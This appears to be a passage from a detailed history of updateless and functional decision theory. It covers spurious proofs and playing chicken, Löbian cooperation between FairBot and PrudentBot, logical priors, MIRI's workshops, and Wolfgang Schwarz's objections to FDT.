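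Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and credited the intuition with "magically knowing them from the start". McAllister answered with three conditions that don't mention winning. The intuition must be certain, its predictions must come true, and it must be right about what would happen if someone overrode one copy's choice. Only two intuitions meet all three conditions in this game, and both win. Nesov objected that mathematical intuition is supposed to be one method for every problem, and he saw no way for such a method to become certain of what the other copy would do. McAllister was right that Dai's definition of UDT1 doesn't rule out success. But the definition leaves the designer to find a suitable intuition for each game, whereas a UDT1.1 agent needs only a fixed rule for breaking ties.

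UDT1.1 works here because the two copies have the same code and want the same thing. Dai had no such solution for agents with different preferences. Suppose two otherwise identical agents get nothing if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose what. The agents would prefer different policies, and Dai could find no principled way for them to settle on one.

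### Replacing intuition with proof

Both versions still relied on the mathematical intuition, and Dai knew that a more accurate intuition could make an agent worse off. Suppose two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly. Once the second agent has computed the first agent's move, it is certain of that move whatever it does itself, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. The second agent can't decide to simulate less, because UDT optimises the agent's output but not how its intuition works.

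In 2010 Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, formalized the intuition. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) considers a program for Newcomb's problem that calls the agent once to get its choice, and calls a predictor with different code to decide whether to fill box B. The program takes no parameters, so its output is already fixed. An agent that looked only for copies of its own code would conclude that it controls the choice but not the prediction. Nesov wanted the agent to discover what depends on its decision by reasoning about the whole program. He called this "ambient control" because the agent may exert control from anywhere in the program where something follows from its decision.

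Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had turned Nesov's idea into an algorithm a few weeks earlier. The function world() calls the function agent() and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of this form:

agent() = a implies world() = u

When the search ends, the agent takes the action a paired with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, it quickly proves that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one. The same method handles counterfactual mugging if world() returns the average of the heads and tails balances. The agent can then prove that paying implies 5,050 and refusing implies 100. *Ambient decision theory*, a LessWrong reference page, describes the approach as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of mathematical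 intuition.

It's strange that this works, because the agent takes only one action, so most of the statements it proves have false premises, and a false premise implies anything. Slepnev argued that the agent can't use this while it is deciding. Suppose it proved that taking both boxes implies $1,000 and also that it implies $500. It could then prove that taking both boxes implies a contradiction, and therefore any sum, such as ten million dollars. It would take both boxes to get the ten million, which would make the premise true and arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent never proves two different values for the same action, and it makes the statement it acts on true by acting on it.

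### Proofs that fulfil themselves

Slepnev's argument assumes that the agent searches long enough to find the proofs its designer intended. Consider a world simpler than Newcomb's problem:

```
world():
    if agent() = 5, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent can take 5 or 10, and should take 10. But suppose it first finds a proof that "agent() = 10 implies world() = 0" and the correct proof that taking 5 yields 5. If it stops searching there, it takes 5. The implication about 10 is then true because its premise is false. LessWrong contributors called such a proof "spurious". Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein, another contributor, with first pointing out the problem.

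Such a proof can really exist. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives one for an agent that knows the order in which it searches. The derivation uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems such as standard arithmetic. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The steps are:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes 5. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take 10, and therefore a proof that taking 10 implies 0.
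2. The agent's search order puts that proof ahead of the correct one about 10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
3. Steps 1 and 2 can be carried out inside the formal system. The system therefore proves that if "the agent takes 5" is provable, the agent takes 5.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that the agent takes 5. If the system proves only truths, the agent does take 5.

The argument fails if the agent doesn't know its search order. If it worked without that knowledge, one could swap the two actions and also prove that the agent takes 10.

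In Slepnev's 2012 example, a malicious program gives the agent a valid proof that 5 is the best it can get. But he warned that the same thing could happen by accident. If world() runs a long calculation before returning 10, the intended proof about 10 gets longer while the spurious one stays short, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one. A commenter had already shown in 2010 that a mathematical intuition could lead an agent to a bad choice while giving high probability only to true statements. Checking an agent's reasoning for errors therefore doesn't protect against spurious proofs, because they are valid.

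Nesov's repair was a rule he had worked out in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) presents a version in which the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks for a payoff for each action and chooses the best. Slepnev called the first step playing chicken with the universe. His agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given statement is provable, so it doesn't need a limit on its search.

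In the 5-and-10 world, the agent can always prove from the source code that taking 10 implies 10. If it could also prove that taking 10 implies 0, it could combine the two and prove that it doesn't take 10. The rule would then make it take 10, and the formal system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, this spurious proof can't exist. The agent never has to apply the rule, and it takes 10.

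No real computer has a halting oracle, so Slepnev also devised a version without one. The agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action, and notes the length L of the longest proof it found. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. In simple problems, this exposes a spurious proof, because the intended proof isn't exponentially longer. Neither version helps when the agent can't prove any payoff for one of its actions, which Slepnev said often happens in games between players who aren't alike.

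Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, playing chicken or its equivalent is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available result. He still disliked it because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. If such an agent is told to take any action it gives probability zero, it may just give that action an infinitesimal probability instead. It was also unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule, although reflective consistency had been the reason for replacing CDT and then TDT.

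## The workshops, MIRI's agenda and the critics, 2010 to 2026

While Nesov and Slepnev were posting their programs on LessWrong, they were writing to Dai, Drescher and others on a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. The list was active by April 2010, though one LessWrong commenter said weeks could pass without a message. The list was separate from the in-person workshops that SIAI began in November 2012, shortly before it renamed itself MIRI.

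### An agent that outthinks its predictor

In April 2010 Drescher sent the list a version of Newcomb's problem that LessWrong calls "agent simulates predictor". The agent can simulate the predictor in full, but the predictor can't run the agent. It knows only that the agent follows UDT and has a great deal of computing power.

The agent does so and learns what the prediction is. The prediction then has probability 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work out that a UDT agent will reason this way, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas a simpler agent that obviously takes one box would have received $1 million.

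Drescher had distilled the problem from the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Dai and others were discussing, in which the second player simulates the first. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011, according to Timelines Wiki, together with a formal version. His agent examines all proofs up to some length M, and his predictor examines only much shorter ones. But the predictor has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. It reasons as follows:

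1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that box B holds some amount X. It will then prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000.
2. The agent will take one box only if it also finds a proof that doing so yields more than X + 1,000.
3. If it did take one box, it would have proved two different payoffs for something it really does, and its proof system would be inconsistent.
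4. The system is consistent, so the agent will take both boxes.

A commenter called the extra axiom an unfair advantage. If each program had such an axiom about the other, both systems would be inconsistent, and without the axiom the predictor would find no proof. This is a fair complaint about the formal version, but Drescher's original version needs only a predictor with a good general understanding of how the agent decides.

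Computing power can also hurt an agent that faces no predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1. The human is one of the "stupid winners" that had troubled Dai in 2009.

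In 2011 Dai sent the list his answer, UDT2. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to run next, whereas earlier versions chose an output. At intervals it interrupts its mathematical reasoning and asks, for each program T, what would follow if it became T now. It then switches to the best option, which may be to keep thinking and ask again later. In Drescher's problem, before simulating the predictor, the agent could become a program that simply takes one box. The predictor could then foresee the choice and would fill box B.

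Nesov replied that this was only a special case of UDT1 in which every output has the form "turn into program T at time t". A harder question is how long the agent should think before it commits itself. In November 2016, Dai wrote that an agent that thinks too briefly has such rough estimates of logical facts that it might make a terrible decision, while one that thinks too long learns facts it would have done better to ignore and loses out in bargaining. If several groups are building AIs, each has a reason to make its AI commit first. Dai wanted to avoid this race but didn't know how.

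### The workshops of 2012 and 2013

MIRI's *Research Workshops* records six meetings in the first fourteen months of the series.

| Meeting | Participants included | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff, Yudkowsky | Self-modifying systems that rely on proof |
| April 2013, Berkeley | The same four, Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch | Programs that cooperate by proof |
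| July 2013, Berkeley | Abram Demski, Fallenstein, Will Sawin | Probabilities for mathematical statements |
| September 2013, Berkeley | Dai, Drescher, Slepnev, Christiano, Kenny Easwaran | Decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Fallenstein | Agents that reason about themselves |
| December 2013, Berkeley | John Baez, Sawin, Soares | Combining logic with probability |

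Much of this work concerned a problem related to decision theory. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can't in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way.

The September meeting brought together people from the mailing list. MIRI credits it with a collection of well-posed problems and "some progress" on formalizing UDT. The three-week April meeting had the clearer result. It improved on earlier work by LaVictoire and led to a paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

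### Cooperation by proof

Suppose two programs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and each can read the other's source code. The easy way to get cooperation is for both players to submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect.

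Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a program called FairBot instead. FairBot searches for a proof, in standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It is easy to see what FairBot does against a program that always defects. Against another FairBot, each program seems to be waiting for the other, and one might expect both searches to fail. Löb's theorem, which trapped an agent into taking 5 when it could have had 10, here gives the better result:

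1. Suppose there is a proof that the two FairBots cooperate.
2. Each FairBot's search would succeed, so each would cooperate.
3. Arithmetic can verify this from the source code. It therefore proves that if the cooperation is provable, then it happens.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that the FairBots cooperate. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

This resolves, for one kind of program, a difficulty Yudkowsky listed in July 2009, where "I cooperate only if you would cooperate if and only if I do" led to an endless nest of conditions. Two FairBots needn't be copies to cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages, and sometimes they can even search for proofs in different formal systems. An opponent can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the opponent will too.

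FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Under Dai's payoffs it gets 5 in that game, when defecting would get it 6. PrudentBot adds a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. For the second proof it uses arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom when it plays FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if arithmetic contains no false proof that DefectBot cooperates.

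| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot gets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| PrudentBot gets | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. Someone could write one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and FairBot would score higher than PrudentBot against it. FairBot and PrudentBot also fall short of a decision theory, because they never compare payoffs. Their designers made that comparison for a single game, whereas an agent with a general theory would have to work out for itself that it should act this way.

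Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a FairBot that stops at proofs of length k also cooperates with a copy of itself once k is large enough. The 2016 paper supplies a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked Löbian cooperation by machine.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

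Slepnev brought a variant of one of Dai's problems to the September workshop. He had described it in an earlier post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even.

You are writing an AI that will face this offer, and you don't know the digit. You give each parity a probability of one half, so an AI that pays is worth $4,950 to you, as with the coin. By the time Omega arrives, the AI can compute the digit and will find that it is even. It could have won the $10,000 only if arithmetic were different. If the AI refuses to pay for this reason, it is not reflectively consistent, because an agent in your position would write a successor that pays. Slepnev concluded that an updateless AI seemed to need a fixed "logical prior" that keeps giving weight to mathematical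 possibilities even after the AI has refuted them. He found this startling and asked for a way to avoid it.

One commenter doubted that the problem made sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, which no correct verification could show. Slepnev agreed that Omega, too, has to reason from an impossible supposition. He liked the suggestion that Omega should compare "if the digit is even, the agent pays" with "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believe whichever has the shorter proof. Another commenter thought the agent should keep the money, because a mathematical discovery changes what all the possible worlds are like, not just which one the agent believes it is in.

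A fixed logical prior could also make an agent handle ordinary bets badly. If it is offered an even bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and bet on the result. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which Slepnev posted in September 2013, describes how he and Christiano looked for a prior that would allow both.

They first tried to build random mathematical theories one axiom at a time, checking only that each new axiom didn't create a short proof of a contradiction. This process could get stuck, because sometimes adding either an axiom or its negation would create one. They then scored complete theories by how many consistency checks they passed, and counted B as following from A if adding B didn't lower the best available score. On this definition, the axioms of arithmetic implied both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

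Their third attempt used the lengths of proofs. Spurious proofs usually start by simulating the agent, which natural proofs of an action's consequences don't need to do. So they imagined generating proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and throwing out the invalid ones. The probability that action a leads to utility u is then:

P(u | a) = weight of proofs that a implies u ÷ weight of proofs that a implies any utility

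If each extra symbol halves a proof's weight, a spurious proof ten symbols longer than the natural one counts for about a thousandth as much. The same method works in a theory with an undiscovered inconsistency, such as arithmetic plus a false statement about a digit of pi. The agent can therefore mix, with equal weight, a theory in which the digit is even and one in which it is odd.

An agent that chose its output this way would still bet blindly on the digit. Slepnev borrowed the fix from UDT2, having the agent choose a program to run, and called the result UDT1.5. In an even $100 bet, any fixed guess averages zero across the two theories, while the program "calculate the digit, then bet on the answer" wins $100 in both. In the mugging, the program that pays loses $100 in one theory and gains $10,000 in the other, so the agent runs it.

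Slepnev presented this as a success, given a suitable prior, but nobody had said how to choose one. The method also assumes that natural proofs are shorter than spurious ones, and Slepnev had shown in 2012 that this assumption can fail when the world runs a long calculation.

### What MIRI took over

Soares and Fallenstein turned the LessWrong work into a research agenda for MIRI. They chose two ideas from UDT to build on. One is policy selection, their name for UDT1.1's choice of a whole policy. The other is the logical counterfactual, which they credit to Yudkowsky and, independently, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

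Their cases involve blackmail. In one, an AI that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, and asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. Before any message arrives, its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that always refuses.

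CDT refuses to pay in that case but fails in another. Here the researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost both sides $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying. A CDT agent that saw this coming could rewrite itself to refuse. But if the researcher has already stolen a copy of the agent's original code and will predict its behaviour from that, the rewrite would have no physical effect on the stolen copy, so the agent concludes that it may be blackmailed anyway and would then be worse off for having committed to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

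This strengthens Yudkowsky's case for getting the theory right before building the machine, since anyone with an AI's old code can set up a dilemma that its later improvements don't cover. Policy selection alone doesn't help, because a CDT agent that chooses policies still treats the stolen copy as independent. With logical counterfactuals, both copies refuse, and the researcher never releases the virus.

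Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in the paper that nobody could define these counterfactuals. Using a graph like TDT's requires a way to recognize the agent's algorithm in a description of the world made of molecules, even if another machine runs it in a different language. Proof search avoids that step, but it goes wrong for very simple algorithms. For example, if a program always outputs "Low", it is provable in arithmetic that it never outputs "Medium". "If it outputs Medium, the best outcome follows" is therefore a theorem, and the method may recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wondered whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

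In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), which combines the two ideas. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function gave a certain output for a certain input, and it counts effects even in situations its observations have ruled out. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion involving MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says that FDT and UDT superseded TDT because a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

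### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He separated the flaws he saw in the paper, which he thought could have been fixed, from his view that the theory is wrong.

One of Schwarz's examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and you can see $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other. FDT recommends leaving the thousand, because if it recommended taking both boxes, the second would probably be empty. Schwarz thinks this is absurd, since you can see that it's full. In another example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "you are being blackmailed" and it is too late to choose not to be.

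Defenders reply that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents may do better across a lifetime, but he thinks a decision theory should be judged by how well it handles the situation the agent is in, however the agent got there. He admits that he can't prove this from neutral premises, and his opponents can't prove their view that way either. This is the same dispute as the earlier one about Rachel and her thousand dollars.

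The blackmail example depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose paying costs you $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e, threatening 1 − e of those who would pay and e of those who would refuse. Refusers lose $1,000,000e on average and payers lose 1 − e dollars, so refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million. With a more ordinary blackmailer, FDT would recommend paying. Schwarz did stipulate an extremely reliable one, so his example stands, but it is less realistic than it sounds.

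A commenter argued in January 2019 that if the predictors are perfect, the cases where FDT does badly can't occur, and that an FDT agent would never receive the threat. Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible. A LessWrong user called dxu argued instead that the person facing the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of you in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that your decision settles whether the threat ever becomes real. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

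Schwarz also offered a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. The 2019 commenter objected that a family in which every generation reasoned this way could never have started. That objection works only if the father certainly followed FDT, and Schwarz had made this only probable.

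Schwarz thought one could get most of FDT's benefits by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent that cares about its twin will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a proud one will defy a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he considered problems of that kind too rare to matter. That argument is weaker for software, since anyone can copy a program or read its code.

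His most damaging criticism concerns logical counterfactuals, which Yudkowsky and Soares had listed as FDT's main open question. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An agent that supposes a false output while remaining certain of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Nobody has said which of FDT's other answers would change if its answer to one problem were different.

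*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) agrees that these counterfactuals lack a mathematical definition, and tries to do without them. Its agents are uncertain about their own policies, and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. This lets them cooperate with those agents using only ordinary Bayesian inference. The drawback is that this approach moves back toward EDT, and the gum problem shows why an agent should be careful about treating its own choices as evidence.

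Defenders of CDT have not conceded either. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes by moving in stages from a smoking version of the gum problem to Newcomb's problem. In an early stage, a lesion affects which decision rule people use, and the paper argues that even FDT should recommend smoking there. It challenges anyone who rejects CDT to say at which stage CDT goes wrong. A defender of FDT can answer that CDT goes wrong once someone predicts the output of the agent's reasoning, because a prediction depends on that output and a lesion doesn't. The challenge is harder for defenders of EDT to answer.

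### Dai's doubts

Dai grew less confident in UDT. In 2016 he sympathized with Nesov and Drescher, who suspected there was a better approach to the problems UDT was meant to solve, but he didn't know what that approach was. By 2023 he was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. UDT had replaced one big open problem, the choice between CDT and EDT, with several.

The race to commit early was one of them, and selfishness was another. UDT ranks whole histories of the world, so it can't represent a preference about what happens to "me" as opposed to an identical copy, although people seem to have such preferences. Dai had also come to see that UDT treats disputes about how to reason when there are many copies of you as disputes about values. On this view, an agent that wakes in a red room and bets as if the coin were fair does so because it cares equally about the world with one copy and the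 world with an astronomical number, not because it is mistaken about the odds.
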